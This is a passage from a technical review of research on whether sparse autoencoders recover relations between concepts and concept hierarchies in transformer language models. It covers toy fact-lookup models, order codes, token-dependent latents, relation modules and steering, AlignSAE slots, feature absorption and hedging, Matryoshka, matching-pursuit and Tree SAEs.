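The score of 0.195 is almost exactly what a perfectly factored dictionary would get. We would also see it if about a fifth of the addresses had their own latent and the rest had nothing. The factored dictionary's score depends on the assumed numbers, and would be 0.33 with 5 relations and 0.10 with 20, but the ambiguity remains in each case. A low joint score therefore can't distinguish an SAE that has failed from one that has split the address into the correct parts.

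At the address head, the scores for the separate parts show partial success. They are far too high for a dictionary with one latent per pair and too low for a clean split. An entity score of 0.585 could come from latents with perfect precision that are active for only 41% of the facts about their entity, such as a latent for "Bob" that is active for four of the ten relations. It could also come from latents that are active for every fact about their entity but have 59% of their activations on other entities, or from a mixture of good and bad latents.

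This result is better evidence of a shortcoming in the SAEs than the joint score, because linear probes identified both parts without error. It also suggests that making combinations rare isn't enough to produce clean latents, as Anders and colleagues expected it would be. But the comparison is only approximate, because these SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their total strength. It is still unknown how well the SAE separated the entity from the relation in the residual stream.

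The size of the SAEs may be part of the problem. A clean dictionary for the address head needs 110 latents, two of them active at a time. With 1,024 latents and eight active, an SAE can reconstruct the addresses in many other ways, and the training objective doesn't favour the clean dictionary. The SAE even has enough latents to use a separate one for each address. Training smaller SAEs with two active latents would show whether the extra capacity causes the problem.

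A fairer joint score would use pairs of latents. It would count "Bob lives in" as detected when the SAE's best latents for "Bob" and "lives in" are both active. A perfectly factored dictionary would then score 1 instead of 0.18.

### Wrong directions or wrong activations

An SAE can fail because its decoder has the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents for a given input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these two failures using synthetic data with known factors, where some combinations of factors occurred only in the test. For example, the training data might pair factor 1 with factor 2 and factor 2 with factor 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. This matters for relations because a model constantly has to represent combinations it hasn't seen.

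One experiment replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the factors almost perfectly, even in new combinations. With the SAE's dictionary, it did not recover them as well, so the main problem was the learned directions, many of which were far from the true ones. An older method of dictionary learning found better directions in small problems, but it also failed when there were many factors.

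The same check would be easy on the toy transformer, because the additive fit gives the directions that a good decoder should contain. But adding the same vector to every u_E and subtracting it from every v_R leaves all the addresses unchanged, so the data determine only the differences among the u_E and among the v_R. A decoder could therefore be correct without matching the fitted vectors one by one, and a fair comparison would use those differences.

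### Order in the size of a latent's activation

Entities and relations play different parts in the fact-lookup model, so a plain sum can hold both. Two items of the same kind need something more to mark their order. *Order by Scale*, which appears on the website of the NeurIPS 2025 conference, again without a track or workshop, studied this in another attention-only transformer. The model's task was to copy two tokens in the right order. It compressed them into one vector of the form

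r = ax + by

where x and y are the tokens' vectors, and the relative size of the weights a and b carries the order. The paper contrasts this with additive matrix binding and describes the result as the first controlled demonstration of such a code in attention-only transformers.

If the first token had a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3, to use invented numbers, an ideal SAE's duck latent would have the value 0.7 when the duck comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. As with the magnitude code described earlier, the two orders look the same if we record only which latents are on.

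F1 has the same problem when it is computed from whether a latent is active, ignoring how strongly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, counts a latent as active whenever its value is above zero. By this rule, the duck latent would score 0.67 as a detector of "duck comes first", because it is active every time the duck comes first, but half of its activations occur when the duck comes second. A latent that responded to ducks equally strongly in either position would get the same score. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of zero, the duck latent would be a perfect detector, while the other latent would do no better than before.

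*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, which the ICML 2026 website also lists without a track or workshop, trained SAEs on this model. In one SAE, the value of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with the difference between the model's attention to the first and second tokens, which corresponds to about 65% of the variance. But 98% of the latents had correlations below 0.004 in absolute value.

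Scaling the latent up or down also made the model swap the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of the outputs where the latent was active. Scaling a latent whose value is zero has no effect, so these figures imply that it was active for about 64% of inputs. For the other 36%, the SAE must encode the order elsewhere.

The intervention is good evidence that the latent's value affects the model's behavior, but it fits a pure magnitude code imperfectly. Turning ax + by into bx + ay requires adding (b − a)(x − y), which is a different vector for each pair of tokens. A latent has one fixed direction, so scaling it can only add a multiple of the same vector. If that swaps the order for many pairs, the activations may also contain a component that is common to all pairs and varies with the attention weights. Position embeddings could produce such a component, because a head that copies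 a token also copies information about its position. The latent may then respond to this shared component rather than to the relative strengths of the two tokens.

Either way, the order can be read only from the SAE's activation values. Someone who looks for a latent that is on in one order and off in the other could wrongly conclude that the SAE had lost the relation.

### Echo features and dark matter

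Wattenberg and Viégas predicted that additive binding would give an SAE duplicate latents, or "echo features", for the same concept in different roles. The fact-lookup model could test this if the same 100 words serve as both entities and payloads. The two heads in its first layer would then write each word into the residual stream in two ways, once as part of an address and once as a payload. An SAE should learn a separate latent for "Paris" in each role, and a single matrix should map one set of directions onto the other. The payload latents are nearly perfect, but the write-up doesn't compare them with entity latents, so the prediction remains untested.

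*Investigating Relational Composition* describes the finding as a small example of the dark-matter concern but not a full dark-matter result. Even that may be too strong for the joint address, because the model answers every question correctly from the SAE's reconstruction, so the active latents must together contain the address. The graded latent also contains information about order. In both models, the SAE preserves at least some of the relational information that we would miss by checking only whether each latent is on or off.

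Wattenberg and Viégas expected SAEs to have the most difficulty with products, which need a direction for every pair of features, and with identifiers that change from text to text. Neither toy model uses these codes, so the strongest versions of the dark-matter prediction also remain untested.

These models are also easier for SAEs than language models are. With 100 entities, 10 relations and 100 payloads, the fact-lookup model needs at most 210 directions to represent its facts, and its residual stream has 256 dimensions, so it doesn't need superposition. A language model probably has far more features than dimensions. If an SAE only partly separates the address under these conditions, we shouldn't expect it to do better when the directions interfere. But we can't extrapolate precisely from this result, because an SAE trained on ordinary text must also divide its latents among many more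 features.

In ordinary text, some combinations are also much more common than others. "Paris", for example, occurs with "France" far more often than with "Peru". An SAE may therefore learn latents for frequent combinations even if the model stores the parts separately. Anders and colleagues listed strongly correlated features and uneven frequencies among the cases they still wanted to study.

Toy models trained on artificial languages can narrow the gap, because these languages have richer structure than lists of facts or pairs of tokens, and researchers still know the rules that generated every sentence. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues trained SAEs on models of three such languages, including nested brackets and a simplified English grammar, and found that interpretable latents often emerged.

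Language models may not use the same codes. An attention-only model that must compress two tokens into one vector may adopt a magnitude code because it has few alternatives, while a larger model could give each position its own directions or keep the tokens in separate vectors. *Order by Scale* proposes removing the constraints on its toy setting and then looking for magnitude codes in language models.

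## Do latents in real language models stand for relations or for tokens?

In a language model, unlike in a toy model, researchers have to infer what a latent represents from the texts that activate it and what changes when they edit the latent. A latent active on "Paris is the capital of France" could represent a word, a pair of words, a type of relation ("capital of") or one instance of that relation (Paris and France). The table shows which sentences would activate it in each case.

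| Sentence | Word "capital" | Paris and France together | Relation type | Relation instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lima is the capital of Peru | yes | no | yes | no |
| Paris is the largest city in France | no | yes | no | no |
| The firm raised capital in France | yes | no | no | no |
| France is governed from Paris | no | yes | yes | yes |

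### Latents that fire for a single token

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They gave the model each token in its vocabulary, preceded only by the marker that begins a text, and recorded which latents became active. In layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token presented this way. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. Only a minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

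They give two reasons for this. First, a token's vector depends mostly on its immediate surroundings. Deleting all but the last three tokens of a text left GPT-2 small's activations fairly similar throughout the network. Second, some short sequences are over a million times more common than others, so an SAE reduces its average error most by memorising the common ones. Larger SAEs made the problem worse because their latents responded to smaller sets of tokens.

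The single-token test can rule out some relations but not others. If a latent is fully active for "Bob" alone, it can't represent the statement that Bob lives in London. But it could represent a fact from training, since a model adds information about France to the vector at "France" even when the prompt contains nothing else. The model might also process a lone "ducks" as the start of a sentence, which would activate a latent for "ducks as subject".

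Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE a lookup table with one vector per token, so that its reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b_d + W_d z + W_lookup(t)

where t is the current token. The table supplies what the token contributes by itself and leaves the latents to account for the context. The modified SAEs reconstructed activations equally well with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to a lone token. In a small blind rating on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average complexity of the latents rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for a standard SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for a top-k SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary, and a latent that depends on context may still represent a topic rather than a relation.

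### Learning from neighbouring tokens

A standard SAE treats every token as a separate example, although the topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next while the part of speech changes. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) uses this difference to separate the two kinds of information. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level content and trains these to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can, while the other 80% account for the rest. A further loss term makes the high-level latents similar at neighbouring tokens and different between unrelated texts.

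On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, about the same as two other types of SAE. Probes on its latents were much better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and little or no worse at identifying parts of speech. On the smaller Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one raised accuracy by 0.11 for identifying the question but lowered it by 0.10 for parts of speech.

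This training makes latents depend less on individual tokens, but it doesn't push them to represent relations. In "The ducks belong to Ann, and the geese belong to Ben", the topic of birds persists but the owner changes halfway, so the high-level latents are better suited to representing the topic than ownership. Wattenberg and Viégas suggested training dictionaries on the differences between tokens, whereas this loss favours what neighbouring tokens have in common. Bhalla and colleagues tested topics, contexts and parts of speech, but not which token relates to which.

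### Testing a label by injecting words

Researchers often look for latents that represent something abstract by comparing two sets of texts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Such a latent may respond to words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait", rather than to reasoning itself. Reasoning isn't a relation between tokens, but a supposed latent for "capital of" may likewise respond to the word "capital" rather than to the relation.

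For each model, layer and reasoning dataset, one study took the 100 latents with the largest difference in activation. For 30–78% of these latents, depending on the setting, just 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the latent's total activation. This doesn't show that those tokens are enough to activate the latent, because a latent could respond to "wait" only when the word occurs in an argument.

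Ma and colleagues tested whether latents respond to particular tokens by injecting a few of a latent's most activating tokens or short phrases into ordinary text. They measured the increase in activation in standard deviations (Cohen's d). In two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, injection had at least a small effect (0.2 or more) on 45–90% of the candidate latents and a large effect (0.8 or more) on 23–66%. They classified each latent by the strongest effect of any injection method, which makes token dependence easier to find. A small effect also doesn't mean that the tokens explain most of what the latent does.

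They had another language model propose what each of 248 of the remaining latents detects and then write counterexamples, which were either ordinary texts expected to activate the latent or paraphrases of reasoning expected not to. None of the 248 passed. This is good evidence against any of them tracking reasoning independently of its wording, although the test is strict because a latent that is usually right can still have counterexamples. A group of latents could also still represent reasoning together.

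Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. The sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each latent's strength and sets small values to zero. Suppose a cue has its own direction and strength 1, while the rest of the signal also has a typical length of 1 but is spread evenly over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but the rest keeps less than 0.3% of its squared length, even if the dictionary contains all 101 directions. The penalty would therefore remove a relation that the model expresses in many different directions, but a relation with a single fixed direction would survive as easily as the cue.

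Token dependence also varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B, injection had a large effect on only 1–2% of candidates and a negligible effect on 44–57%. But there too, none of the latents that were tested further passed.

### Groups of latents for countries and relations

The best evidence for relations also comes from Gemma-2-2B. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of latents that are active together across layers. For each prompt, they collected the five most active latents at every token in every layer. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activations over the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, and dropped latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text. They treated the remaining connected groups as candidate modules.

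They then selected the modules whose removal changed the model's output most and in a way that made sense. When the model was asked about China's capital, removing the module for China made it name other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw, while removing the module for capitals made it more likely to answer "China". The modules for countries and for translation languages contain only the latents that recurred across prompts.

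Deng and colleagues steered the model by removing the module for one part of the question and amplifying another module. When they asked for China's language but replaced the language module with the capital module, the model answered "Beijing" with 96% probability. The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer on prompts worded differently from those used to identify the modules.

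| Modules replaced | Country facts | Translation | Changes to verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or word | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Groups of latents (modules) worked modestly better than individual latents. For country facts, using only each module's most influential latent still succeeded in 83% of cases when changing the country, 83% when changing the relation and 75% when changing both. A single latent can therefore change which relation the model answers about, across several countries.

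One example suggests that the capital module represents something more specific than a kind of answer, such as "a city". Deng and colleagues asked the model for China's currency, but replaced the China module with the Nigeria module and the currency module with the capital module. The model gave Abuja, the capital, a probability of 70% and Lagos, the largest city, 25%. The capital module might still represent only "a city", while the country module makes words associated with the country more likely. Repeating the experiment for many countries whose capital is not the largest city would test this alternative directly.

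The module might also represent the word "capital", but the layer where it starts gives some reason to doubt this. Most country modules start in the first layer, whereas the modules for capital, currency and language start at layer 11 (layers are numbered 0 to 25). Whether the module represents the word or the relation matters less for steering than for interpretation, because a latent for a word that names a relation could also determine which relation the model uses.

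The results for verbs are much weaker. Steering never switched the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense. The best modules were specific to each combination of verb and relation, and removing them reduced accuracy on all three tasks to 63–73%. By contrast, removing country-fact modules left other country facts intact and reduced translation accuracy only to 93%.

The study is also small, with 10 countries, 11 words for translation and 8 verbs, and the researchers chose some of the modules by hand. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had an automatic description that mentioned Spain, and some latents for translation languages had descriptions about programming. A search through such descriptions could therefore miss latents that affect a relation.

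### Grammatical latents

A latent that represents the plural in many languages can't depend on a short list of tokens. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for such latents in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using sentences in 23 languages. They trained a probe for each grammatical concept, such as gender or tense, in each language, and found the 32 latents that most affected each probe's prediction. Languages shared up to half of these latents for the same concept. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

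In Llama-3-8B, deleting every latent that was influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which is close to chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%. Changing a single latent while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation, usually without affecting the other concepts. This didn't work reliably for every concept.

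These latents are abstract, but they represent properties of words. The probes received the sum of a sentence's token vectors, and no one can tell from that sum which noun goes with which verb. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some latents strongly affected a probe but had no similar effect on the model's output.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced grammatical number from the noun to the verb in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained SAEs on parts of Pythia-70M and studied prompts such as "the men in the park", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They report latents for plural nouns, for plural subjects of the main clause and for producing a plural verb. Removing the plural latents from the subject's token made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the opposite effect. Results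 were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The latent for plural subjects comes closest to representing a syntactic relation, because it depends on the noun's role as well as its form. Like the word-in-role latents that Zhang and McCoy constructed, it doesn't specify which verb the noun belongs to. The intervention shows that the model uses the noun's number when choosing the verb, but it doesn't show that a latent at either word represents the link between them.

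Latents for the singular were less effective than those for the plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that Pythia-70M marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. If so, a latent's inactivity can carry information, and a search for a "singular" latent could fail even though the model distinguishes the two. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found latents that were active on plural nouns but had no effect on the verb.

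### Reserving a latent for each relation

Instead of searching for a relation's latent after training, researchers can assign one in advance. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, did this with GPT-2, which they first fine-tuned on invented biographies. The questions covered 1,000 people and six relations, such as birth city, employer and university. After training an ordinary SAE on the model's activations, they reserved one latent, or slot, for each relation and continued training with three additional losses:

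1. The first rewards the correct slot for being the most active one.
2. The second penalises correlations between the slots and the other latents, so that information about the relation doesn't leak into those latents.
3. The third trains a small separate network to predict the answer from the slots.

In layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of questions with new wording. An ordinary SAE spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents.

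To test whether the slots affect the model's answers, Yang and colleagues added one slot's decoder direction v to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

For example, adding the university direction to a question about someone's birth date changed the answer from the date to "Wesleyan University". A swap counts as successful only if the model gives that person's own university. At a strength of α = 2, swaps succeeded 84.7% of the time according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives 94.8%. The success rate fell to 54% at α = 1 and 23% at α = 10. When swaps failed at α = 2, three quarters of the wrong answers were of the right kind, such as another university.

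Being able to read the relation from the slots did not guarantee being able to control it through them. Without the penalty on correlations, the right slot was the most active for 69% of questions with new wording, but swaps succeeded less than 5% of the time. Without the third loss, the most active slot was right about as often as chance, but swaps at a much higher strength succeeded 72% of the time.

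### Is a supervised slot a natural feature?

Yang and colleagues chose the relations and trained the SAE to separate them, so a clean slot doesn't show that the model itself has one feature per relation. They acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping comes from this supervision and may not reflect the model's own structure. The fine-tuning is a further problem because it taught GPT-2 to answer questions about exactly these relations.

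The swaps are better evidence than the clean slots. None of the losses trains the SAE to change GPT-2's answer, so successful swaps depend on how the model already responds to these directions. They show that the model uses information about the requested relation, and that a single direction can often change that information. But the swaps would also work if the model represented a relation with several smaller features whose sum happened to lie along that direction.

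A control like Hewitt and Liang's would assign slots to arbitrary groups of relations, such as one slot for both birth date and employer. If these slots also became clean, their cleanness would be little evidence about the model's own features. In a second experiment, with 20 relations and questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", a linear probe identified the relation almost perfectly. The probe was less effective for swaps than the slots were, so the slots' advantage there is in controlling the model rather than in decoding the relation.

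Latents from SAEs trained without labels are better candidates for natural features. Deng and colleagues used such SAEs and found that steering only the most influential latent for a country relation often changed the answer. They chose these latents by their effects, so a stronger test would choose the latent for "capital" using some countries and then use it to steer answers about others.

### From relation types to instances

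The country modules and the AlignSAE slots are evidence that some latents stand for relation types. Both change which relation the model applies, while the answer still depends on the country or person. The slots are stronger evidence that the latents do more than encourage a certain kind of answer, because the model has to produce the right university out of many.

Neither study shows that a latent represents a particular instance of a relation, such as Paris being the capital of France. Deng and colleagues got the model to produce "Abuja" by activating separate modules for Nigeria and capitals, apparently without having to activate a latent for the pair. The verb modules are tied to specific combinations, such as the past tense of "break", but steering with them works too poorly to be good evidence that latents represent instances.

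Some of the latents that Dooms and Wilhelm found for common pairs of tokens could represent familiar facts. A latent for "Paris, France" might represent that Paris is the capital of France, or just that the two words often occur together. Testing it on "Paris is the largest city in France" and "France is governed from Paris" would help distinguish these possibilities. It should respond to both sentences if it represents the pair, but only to the second if it represents the capital relation.

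Facts that a text states for the first time, such as where Alice and Bob live, are harder to represent this way because they don't recur in the SAE's training data.

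## Can sparse autoencoders recover hierarchies of concepts?

A duck is a bird in every text, so an SAE has far more chances to learn this relation than a newly stated fact about Alice or Bob. It could represent the relation without a latent for "is a kind of" if the "bird" latent were active whenever the "duck" latent is, but not the other way round. Standard SAEs often fail to show this pattern, largely because of the sparsity that makes their latents readable.

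### How a general latent loses its special cases

Suppose a model adds a unit vector p to its activation for every bird and also adds a perpendicular unit vector c for every duck, following the geometry Park and colleagues proposed. A robin then gives p, and a duck gives p + c. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct these activations perfectly.

| Directions of the two latents | Activity for a robin | Activity for a duck | Total for a duck |
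|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

A penalty on total strength favours the second dictionary. So does a limit on the number of active latents, because a duck now needs one instead of two. This is called feature absorption, and it turns the "bird" latent into a latent for birds other than ducks. The encoder can easily produce this result by reading the "bird" latent along p − c, which gives 1 for a robin and 0 for a duck. The latent's decoder direction is still p, so someone who inspects only the decoder won't notice the problem.

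The direction of the "duck" latent, which has a cosine of 0.71 with p, still encodes that a duck is a bird. But anyone who uses only the "bird" latent to find or delete information about birds will miss the information in the "duck" latent.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of absorption from a small transformer trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. Larger dictionaries have more latents available for special cases, so they tend to make absorption worse.

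In feature splitting, the general latent disappears altogether. For example, an SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

A smaller dictionary has too few latents to give special cases their own, but it distorts general latents in a different way, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for birds and ducks, where every bird contains the direction p and ducks also contain c. A quarter of the inputs contain a bird, and a fifth of those birds are ducks. If the latent points along p, it misses c for every duck, and the expected squared error is 0.05. Tilting it towards c makes the reconstruction slightly worse for robins and much better for ducks. If we ignore the offsets, the best direction is about p + 0.24c, which lowers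 the error to 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with these probabilities, its latent contained about a quarter as much of c as of p.

The reconstruction loss causes hedging, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a pure one. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two concepts tend to occur together, a latent for one can pick up part of the other, although a strong sparsity penalty sometimes prevents this. If they tend to exclude each other, the latent for one picks up a negative part of the other. In these two cases, an SAE with enough latents for both concepts learned them correctly.

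Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If there had been hedging, the old latents' directions should lose the parts that the new latents now represent. The researchers tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The effect was by far the strongest in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, but it was present at every size. In one SAE, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

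Changing the dictionary size therefore trades one problem for the other, and researchers have tried changing the training objective or the encoder instead.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and requires several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the activation on their own. Bussmann and colleagues minimise

Σₘ ‖x − (b_d + Σᵢ≤ₘ zᵢdᵢ)‖²

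where m runs over the chosen prefix lengths, zᵢ is the value of latent i and dᵢ its decoder direction. A further term keeps latents from going unused. Suppose the "bird" latent is in the first prefix and the "duck" latent is not. For a duck, the first prefix has a squared error of 1 if the "bird" latent is active and 2 if it is silent, so absorption now has a cost. This protection works only between levels. If both latents are in the first prefix, the objective still favours absorption.

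Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on 20 artificial features arranged in a tree, where each child feature could occur only with its parent. In a standard SAE, the parents' latents turned off when their child features were active, but in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed on.

They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with a first prefix of 2,048 latents. They compared these with a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents per token. They measured absorption using words' first letters. A probe identified the direction for a feature such as "starts with E", and they counted how often the matching latent was inactive on a word starting with E while a latent for that specific word activated in its place. The results are for SAEs with an average of 40 active latents per token.

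| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss in reconstruction is small, and training took about 50% longer. However, the absorption test only concerns spelling. It shows that a general latent can still activate on special cases, but not that the SAE represents ducks as a kind of bird.

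The short prefixes are also narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues therefore say the method trades absorption for hedging. Absorption subtracts some of c from the "bird" latent's encoder direction and hedging adds some, so they propose giving the shorter prefixes less weight in the loss, which can make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level recovered the features almost perfectly.

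On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE beat the standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including feature splitting. One measure of how well latents separate correlated concepts kept improving at higher weights, which they can't fully explain. They also show that a single weight can't always cancel both errors for every concept.

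### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. A standard encoder computes all the latents at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that starts with the residual r = x − b_d and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent whose direction d has the largest inner product with r.
2. Add that inner product to the latent's value.
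3. Subtract (d·r)d from r.

It stops after a set number of steps or when little of the activation is left. Training minimises the remaining error. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so once "bird" has accounted for p, only c is left for "duck".

They tested this on an artificial tree adapted from Bussmann and colleagues, and varied the similarity between siblings. Standard SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it, but gave siblings negatively correlated directions. The matching pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings when their correlation was 0 or 0.3. At 0.9, it kept the levels separate but lost the similarity. The comparison was not entirely equal, because the other SAEs had to meet a sparsity target while matching pursuit could take as many steps as it needed.

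Matching pursuit can still leave the "bird" latent inactive in the duck example. If the dictionary already contains p and (p + c)/√2, their inner products with p + c are 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit picks the combined latent first. That latent reconstructs p + c exactly and leaves no residual for the "bird" latent. This outcome may have been less likely in the artificial tree because the strengths of parent and child varied independently there, and a single combined latent can't reconstruct every mixture of the two.

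Results from a language model are much less favourable. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several SAEs on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction, but it did significantly worse than a standard top-k SAE on absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues also found that matching pursuit gave better reconstruction at equal sparsity in four vision models, but they present it as a way to test assumptions about how models arrange concepts, not as a superior SAE.

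### Explicit links between latents

Neither a Matryoshka SAE nor matching pursuit specifies which latent is the parent of which. Researchers usually infer this afterwards, counting one latent as the parent of another if it is active in nearly all the cases where the other is. Cao and colleagues show that this criterion finds false parents. One latent responded to words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it counted as the parent of a latent for those two words. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of a great many others.

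They therefore add a second condition, that the parent's direction should help to reconstruct the child's concept. If d* is the direction of a probe trained to detect the child's concept, the score for a pair is

min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

In the duck example, if d* points along p + c, p and c each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. The dictionary with absorption gets the same score, since its directions have cosines of 0.71 and 1. The new condition can exclude unrelated parents but can't detect absorption, so it has to be combined with the first condition.

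The Tree SAE builds parent-child links into its dictionary. It divides the latents into levels and assigns each latent either one parent from an earlier level or none. It sets a child's value to zero unless its parent is active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level. During training, the algorithm periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

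The argument for this loss is based on the case of one parent and one child, on inputs that contain the child's concept. The ordinary loss can reach its minimum even if the parent is unrelated to the child, as long as the child reconstructs the concept alone. The loss by levels rules this out, but it allows the parent to represent the child's concept directly. Representing the concept directly is an extreme form of the tendency that causes hedging, though in practice a parent's other children should limit it.

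On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE performed roughly as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and top-k SAEs. It also had far more parent–child pairs that met both conditions. That result is less independent, because Cao and colleagues designed the SAE to satisfy the conditions they used to score it, and some of its assigned pairs still failed the second condition. The main drawback is that many of its latents never become active. A tree also allows only one parent per latent, so "duck" can't belong under both "bird" and "food".

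### How good are the hierarchies?

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy. Here they are for the latents "bird" and "duck":

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent stands for one understandable concept |
| Abstractness | "Duck" is more specific than "bird" |
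| Sibling similarity | "Duck" resembles "robin" and the other kinds of bird |
| Implication | "Bird" is active whenever "duck" is |
| Dominance | "Bird" is usually at least as active as "duck" |
| Refinement | When "bird" is active, some kind of bird usually is too |
| Correlation | "Bird" is more active when its kinds are more active |

They tested six types of SAE on representations of images from three models, so the results may not carry over to text. The six were a top-k SAE, a matching pursuit SAE, an SAE that groups its latents without nesting them, H-SAE, which has a fixed hierarchy, and two Matryoshka SAEs. One Matryoshka SAE nests dictionaries, as Bussmann and colleagues do, and the other nests levels of sparsity. For all but H-SAE, they inferred the links between latents from how often the latents were active together.

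Even the top-k SAE, trained without any hierarchical objective, learned latents that formed sensible groups. About a third of its latents had a place in the hierarchy, and these did well on abstractness and sibling similarity. Most SAEs produced only two levels, but the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity produced more. For example, it linked birds to chickens, and chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries learned mainly broad concepts, and its child latents were hardly more specific than their parents. So an SAE can have a low absorption rate on first letters without learning a good hierarchy.

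Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy on CLIP, because similar latents were rarely active together. In H-SAE, parents and children were active together by design, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. Forcing latents to be active together evidently doesn't ensure that their concepts form a hierarchy.

Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which both latents are active but the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. The dictionary with absorption in the duck example does this. If the activation is p + sc, with s between 0 and 1, the "bird" latent has the value 1 − s, so it weakens as the duck component grows and reaches zero only when s = 1. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced the hard form but still showed the soft one.

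However, a low score on the correlation requirement doesn't always indicate absorption. With the dictionary p and c, the "bird" latent stays at 1 regardless of s, so the correlation is zero even though the dictionary is correct. A clearly negative correlation would be better evidence of absorption.

### When sparsity removes the special cases

If sparsity pressure is strong enough, an SAE may represent only the general concept. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this is advantageous. The paper also calls this absorption, but here the parent replaces its children, the reverse of what happened in the duck example.

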